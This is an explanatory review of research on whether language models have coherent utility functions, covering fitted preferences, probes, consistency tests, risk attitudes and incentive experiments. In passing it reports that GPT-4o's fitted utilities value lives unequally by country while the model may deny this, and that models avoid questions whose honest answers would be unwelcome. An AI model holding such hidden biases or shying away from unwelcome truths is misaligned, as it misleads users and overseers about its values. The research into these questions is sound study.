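Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose a kayak has a mean utility of 1.0 and a pet parrot 0.4, each with a variance of 0.5. The gap between the means is 0.6 and the square root of the summed variances is 1, so the model picks the kayak with probability Φ(0.6), or 73%. If both variances were 2, the probability would fall to 62%.

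If we add $10, with a mean of −0.3 and a variance of 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will pick the kayak over the money 90% of the time, even if nobody has asked it about that pair. Mazeika and colleagues tested their fits on such unseen pairs. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, and the fit predicts the choices between them from only 1,000 numbers, a mean and a variance for each outcome. The researchers also fixed the outcomes in advance, so a good fit is not trivial, as it would be for a utility function written to match known behaviour.

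The fitted utility functions predicted unseen choices more accurately for larger models. Larger models also had circular preferences among three outcomes less often, and the largest had them in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of three choices are cycles.

### Lotteries, means and free choices

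An expected utility maximiser must also value a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. If a model gives $100 a utility of 1 and $0 a utility of 0, an even chance of $100 should have a utility of 0.5. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to lotteries and to their prizes, and found that the gap between a lottery's fitted utility and this average shrank as models became more capable. The gap also shrank for events whose probabilities were not stated. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the average utility of each possible Democratic candidate winning, weighted by their chances.

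Another test was similar to checking Bellman consistency. The team wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations that could lead to either of two endings. If the endings have utilities of 1 and 0, a start with a 70% chance of the better ending should have a utility of 0.7, and a start with a 20% chance should have a utility of 0.2. The utilities of more capable models fitted this pattern better. The fit was much worse when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as ones that made a promotion less likely after hard work, so the pattern depends on what the models know about causes.

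The researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the ranking holds in another format, although in both formats the researchers asked the model what it would choose from the same options.

One result fits less well with the picture of growing consistency. The team offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum later, and found that more capable models follow hyperbolic discounting more closely, as people do. Under a simple hyperbolic rule, money n months away is worth 1/(1 + n) of its face value. Someone who follows this rule prefers $100 now to $150 in a month, because the later $150 is worth only $75 to them. But they prefer $150 in thirteen months to $100 in twelve ($10.70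 against $7.70), so after a year they will change their mind. A constant discount factor never causes such reversals. Mazeika and colleagues emphasise instead that hyperbolic discounting gives the distant future considerable weight.

"Utility Engineering" estimates exchange rates between goods by fitting a curve of the form U(N) = a ln(N) + b to each good, where N is the quantity. If two goods have a = 1 and their values of b differ by 2.3, ten units of the good with the lower b are worth one unit of the other, because ln 10 is about 2.3. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, a finding that disturbed many readers. The same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly.

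### Probes for the fitted utilities

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for the utilities inside the models. They gave a model one outcome at a time and trained a linear probe on its activations to predict the outcome's mean utility and variance. The probe predicted choices better in deeper layers and in larger models, where it was almost as accurate as the utilities fitted directly to the choices. They conclude that the models represent utility internally.

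Researchers can use the probes to read the ranking from the activations, but the team doesn't report changing the activations to see whether the choices change, a test the mechanistic interpretation needs. Larger models also represent the meaning of text in more detail, which might make many rankings easier to read from them, including ones that play no part in their choices. A useful comparison would be a probe trained to predict somebody else's ranking from the same activations.

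The fitted utilities also depend on the prompt. When the researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians, the fitted utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. A fitted utility function therefore describes a model answering under a particular prompt, and the same weights may need a different function under another prompt.

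### Making an option better

If someone prefers a mediocre generator to a parrot, they should also prefer an excellent generator to the parrot. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, turned this into a test. They took outcomes from Mazeika's set and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, changing one property at a time. After checks by people and by another model, they kept 100 seven-step "ladders". They then had various models, in 16 set-ups, compare every step with the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times each.

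When a model compares each step of a ladder with the same other outcome, the share of times it picks the ladder's version should never fall from one step to the next. On average, only 59.5% of these sequences of shares met this condition. Yet when the models chose between steps of the same ladder, they picked the better version 97.3% of the time. They could tell which version was better but didn't consistently pick it more often over other outcomes.

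The table shows the share of sequences that passed when models answered at once and when they reasoned in writing first:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped in five of the six cases. Size did not reliably help, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues therefore doubt that coherent values emerge as models grow.

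However, their pass rate is a harsh and somewhat odd measure. A sequence fails if the share drops from 90% to 85% at one step, even though the model still prefers both versions to the other outcome and there is no preference cycle. A flat sequence also passes, even if the model ignores the improvements. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate but the smallest share of sequences with a statistically clear upward trend, 58.0%. A GLM-4.5 model without any training as an assistant had the lowest pass rate, 10.1%, although its sequences fitted a rising curve very closely. The researchers scored that model from its probabilities rather than from sampled answers, so tiny dips probably counted as failures.

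Across all the models, 77.2% of sequences showed an upward trend in a statistical test. The results are therefore consistent with a noisy utility function that predicts most choices, but not with a precise ranking that determines all of them.

### From principles to cases

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, changed the situation instead of the option. They asked models about general principles and then about particular cases. For example, they asked whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, then asked the model to fill in "she" or "he" in a sentence about a nurse or an engineer. Over 23 such sets of questions, the probability of following a principle changed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

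Some changes are consistent. In one set, the general question was whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner, and the case asked the model to choose a partner while playing a character. A model could consistently answer that most people care more about looks and still give the character different tastes. In another set, the model could sacrifice one person to save five, and then two to save five. Someone might reasonably accept only the first trade. The averages are still large enough to show that a model's statement of a principle is a poor guide to its answers in particular cases.

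### Testing the axioms on investments

It is easier to tell which answers are consistent when the choices involve money. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation. They started from the fact that a language model samples each token with probability proportional to exp(u/τ), where u is the token's logit and the temperature τ controls how random the choice is. This is equivalent to adding a random number to each logit and picking the highest total, so one can treat the logits as utilities and the sampling as noise.

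The equivalence holds for any set of logits, however senseless, so it doesn't show that a model has stable preferences. That depends on whether the logits stay consistent when the question changes. Buchanan and Foster tested this with six conditions from economics, each scored from 0 to 1. The table gives the lowest and highest average among the twelve models:

| Condition | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
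| The model answers with one of the offered labels | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| It treats two identical investments alike | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| It prefers a higher return with less risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Its choices among three investments form no cycle | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Its preferences change without jumps | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Adding a clearly worse third option leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122 | 0.920 |

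The models did well on the conditions about order and badly on those about presentation. Gemma 4 averaged 0.122 on the last condition, which corresponds to odds that change by a factor of about 15 when the useless third option appears. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 for treating identical investments alike, which means they nearly always picked the same label.

Mazeika and colleagues noticed the same bias towards one label and interpreted it as a way to express indifference when the model has to choose. Their evidence is that the utilities fit better after averaging over both orders, which turns "always A" into an even split. But averaging would also improve the fit if the model were simply biased towards A. Suppose being listed first adds 3 to an option's logit, and the model prefers x to y by 1. With x first, x leads by 4 and the model picks it 98% of the time. With y first,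 y leads by 2 and the model picks x only 12% of the time. The average is 55%, which looks like near-indifference, although without the bias the model would pick x 73% of the time. Buchanan and Foster avoid this problem in models with visible logits by averaging the logit gaps, which recovers the preference of 1. Most of their other tests also use this correction, so the high scores describe preferences with the bias removed, whereas an ordinary user sees the options in only one order.

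They then fitted a utility function to the choices:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is now the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in per cent, and a higher β means more aversion to risk. Every model was risk-averse, with β ranging from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose a safe investment has a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one has 12% and 30%. The fitted utilities of the safe and risky investments are 7.5 and 8.8 for Qwen, and 6.1 and 0.1 for Ministral. When each model's fitted noise is included, Qwen picks the risky investment 60% of the time and Ministral picks the safe one 64% of the time. The choice of model therefore affects how much risk a person takes when they let it invest for them.

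Fine-tuning can change a model's attitude to risk. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen values of β, one nearly risk-neutral and one risk-averse, and its later choices closely matched the targets. Developers can evidently train a model to make choices that fit a simple utility function, at least for questions of this form.

### Preferred outcomes as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models work harder to get what they want, as people usually do. They first repeated the fitting procedure on seven models with four sets of outcomes: saving people of various religions, saving people from various countries, saving animals of various species, and adopting various US policies. The 28 fits predicted unseen choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889.

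Some of that accuracy was easy to achieve. For religions, where the mean was highest at 0.986, each model's three top-ranked outcomes each saved 1,000 people and its three lowest each saved one. Ranking outcomes only by the number of people saved would predict many of those choices. Policies have no such numbers, but their mean accuracy was still 0.921.

The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that, if the model's text won, a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome. In one version, this outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two texts without seeing the promised outcomes. The table shows how often the text from the first condition won, leaving out ties, along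 with the results of several other comparisons:

| First condition | Second condition | First wins |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| High-ranked outcome | Treatment at a children's hospital | 48.6% |
| Told to make a great effort | Not told | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" | Told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The first two results are indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit from the high-ranked outcome. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't produce better work than a competition with no stated prize. Larger gaps in utility had no reliable effect, and essays written with reasoning switched on gave the same result.

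A utility maximiser could behave this way if effort cost it nothing. Suppose trying harder raises the chance of winning by 0.2. A prize worth 3 then adds 0.6 to expected utility, and a prize worth 0.5 adds 0.1. If effort costs 0.3, only the first prize is worth it, but if effort is free, the maximiser should do its best for both. This doesn't explain the results, because the models weren't already doing their best. Telling them to try harder improved the work in 25 of 28 combinations. (Some of the improvement was in length, since the reports grew by about 66 words and the judges tended to favour longer ones.)

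Perhaps the models treated the sponsor as fiction. Zhou and Ackerman's last comparison is evidence against this, because promising a harmful outcome made the writing worse. But training models to avoid helping with harm could produce that effect even if they didn't believe in the sponsor. So a model might still work harder for an outcome it expected to happen. The experiment does rule out that a highly ranked outcome motivates these models simply by appearing as a prize in the prompt. Zhou and Ackerman left out the most advanced models because of the cost.

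### Choosing work and then doing it

The choices described so far, including Gu's particular cases, were hypothetical. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) instead gave pairs of tasks to 20 models from ten companies. Each model had to name one task from each pair and then start on it.

In the first experiment, models chose between a short and a long version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. Models tended to choose the short version more often for tedious tasks than for creative tasks of the same length. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, this gap increased with general capability, with a correlation of 0.83.

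The second experiment used 200 questions in ten categories. Nine categories came from Quora. For the tenth, the researchers let models write whatever they liked, then worked out questions that would prompt similar texts. Nearly all the models liked this category best. This finding is more interesting than another good fit within one format because it connects what models write freely with what they pick in forced choices. But the models also preferred well-written questions, so they may have liked the tenth category best because its questions were better written than those from Quora.

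The models avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The effect was 310 points on the Elo scale, which lowers the chance of such a question being chosen over an otherwise similar one from 50% to about 14%. In a third experiment, with tasks from real occupations, models preferred professional and technical work to real estate, although they agreed less with each other about tasks than about questions.

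Wang and colleagues also repeated Mazeika's analysis of consistency. With the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer preference cycles (a correlation of −0.67). Excluding models with a strong bias towards the first or second position weakened the correlation to −0.60. For occupational tasks, the correlation after the same exclusion was only −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance with 13 models. The researchers prefer the results for all models, since cycles caused by position bias are still inconsistencies. This is reasonable for measuring how consistently a model behaves. But if capable models have fewer cycles mainly because they are less biased by position, the trend is weak evidence that they are developing values.

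### The case for taking the utilities seriously

Defenders of the utility approach can accept most of these results. They never claimed that models are perfect maximisers, and a random-utility model allows for some inconsistent answers. They can point out that several kinds of consistency improve together as models become more capable, including some that nobody obviously trained for, such as consistency in valuing lotteries. The rankings are also robust to changes in the prompt. For GPT-4o and its smaller version, Mazeika and colleagues found strong correlations between the utilities they obtained in seven languages, with different wordings and labels, and after long stretches of unrelated programming work.

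They also have a good answer to the experiment on incentives, which is that effort is the wrong measure of a model's preferences. People's effort shows what they want because work is tiring and takes time from other things. A language model writing an essay has no obvious equivalent, so its preferences might affect what it chooses without affecting how well it writes. Zhou and Ackerman themselves cite work by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and their refusals, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. When a company lets an agent decide whom to help or what to buy, the agent's choices matter more than how well it writes.

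This reply narrows the claim to questions of the kind used in the fit, where transitive answers and accurate predictions for unseen pairs support the behavioural reading. So far, the same ranking seems to guide some of a model's decisions elsewhere but not others. The fits also can't distinguish a model that acts on its ranking from one that has learned which of two statements sounds like better news, because both would give the same answers.

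Retraining a model's ranking could separate these possibilities. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer like a simulated assembly of American citizens, which raised its agreement with the assembly on unseen pairs from 73.2% to 90.6%. In open questions, the model named its highest-utility option 30.0% of the time after the training, down from 36.6%. The score could have stayed similar because the model's open answers followed its new utilities, or because the training hardly changed the utilities of those options. Researchers could reverse the model's ranking of some charities and then have it manage a real donation budget, without asking which charity it prefers. If it gave more to the charities that now ranked higher, the fitted utilities would predict both its answers and its actions.
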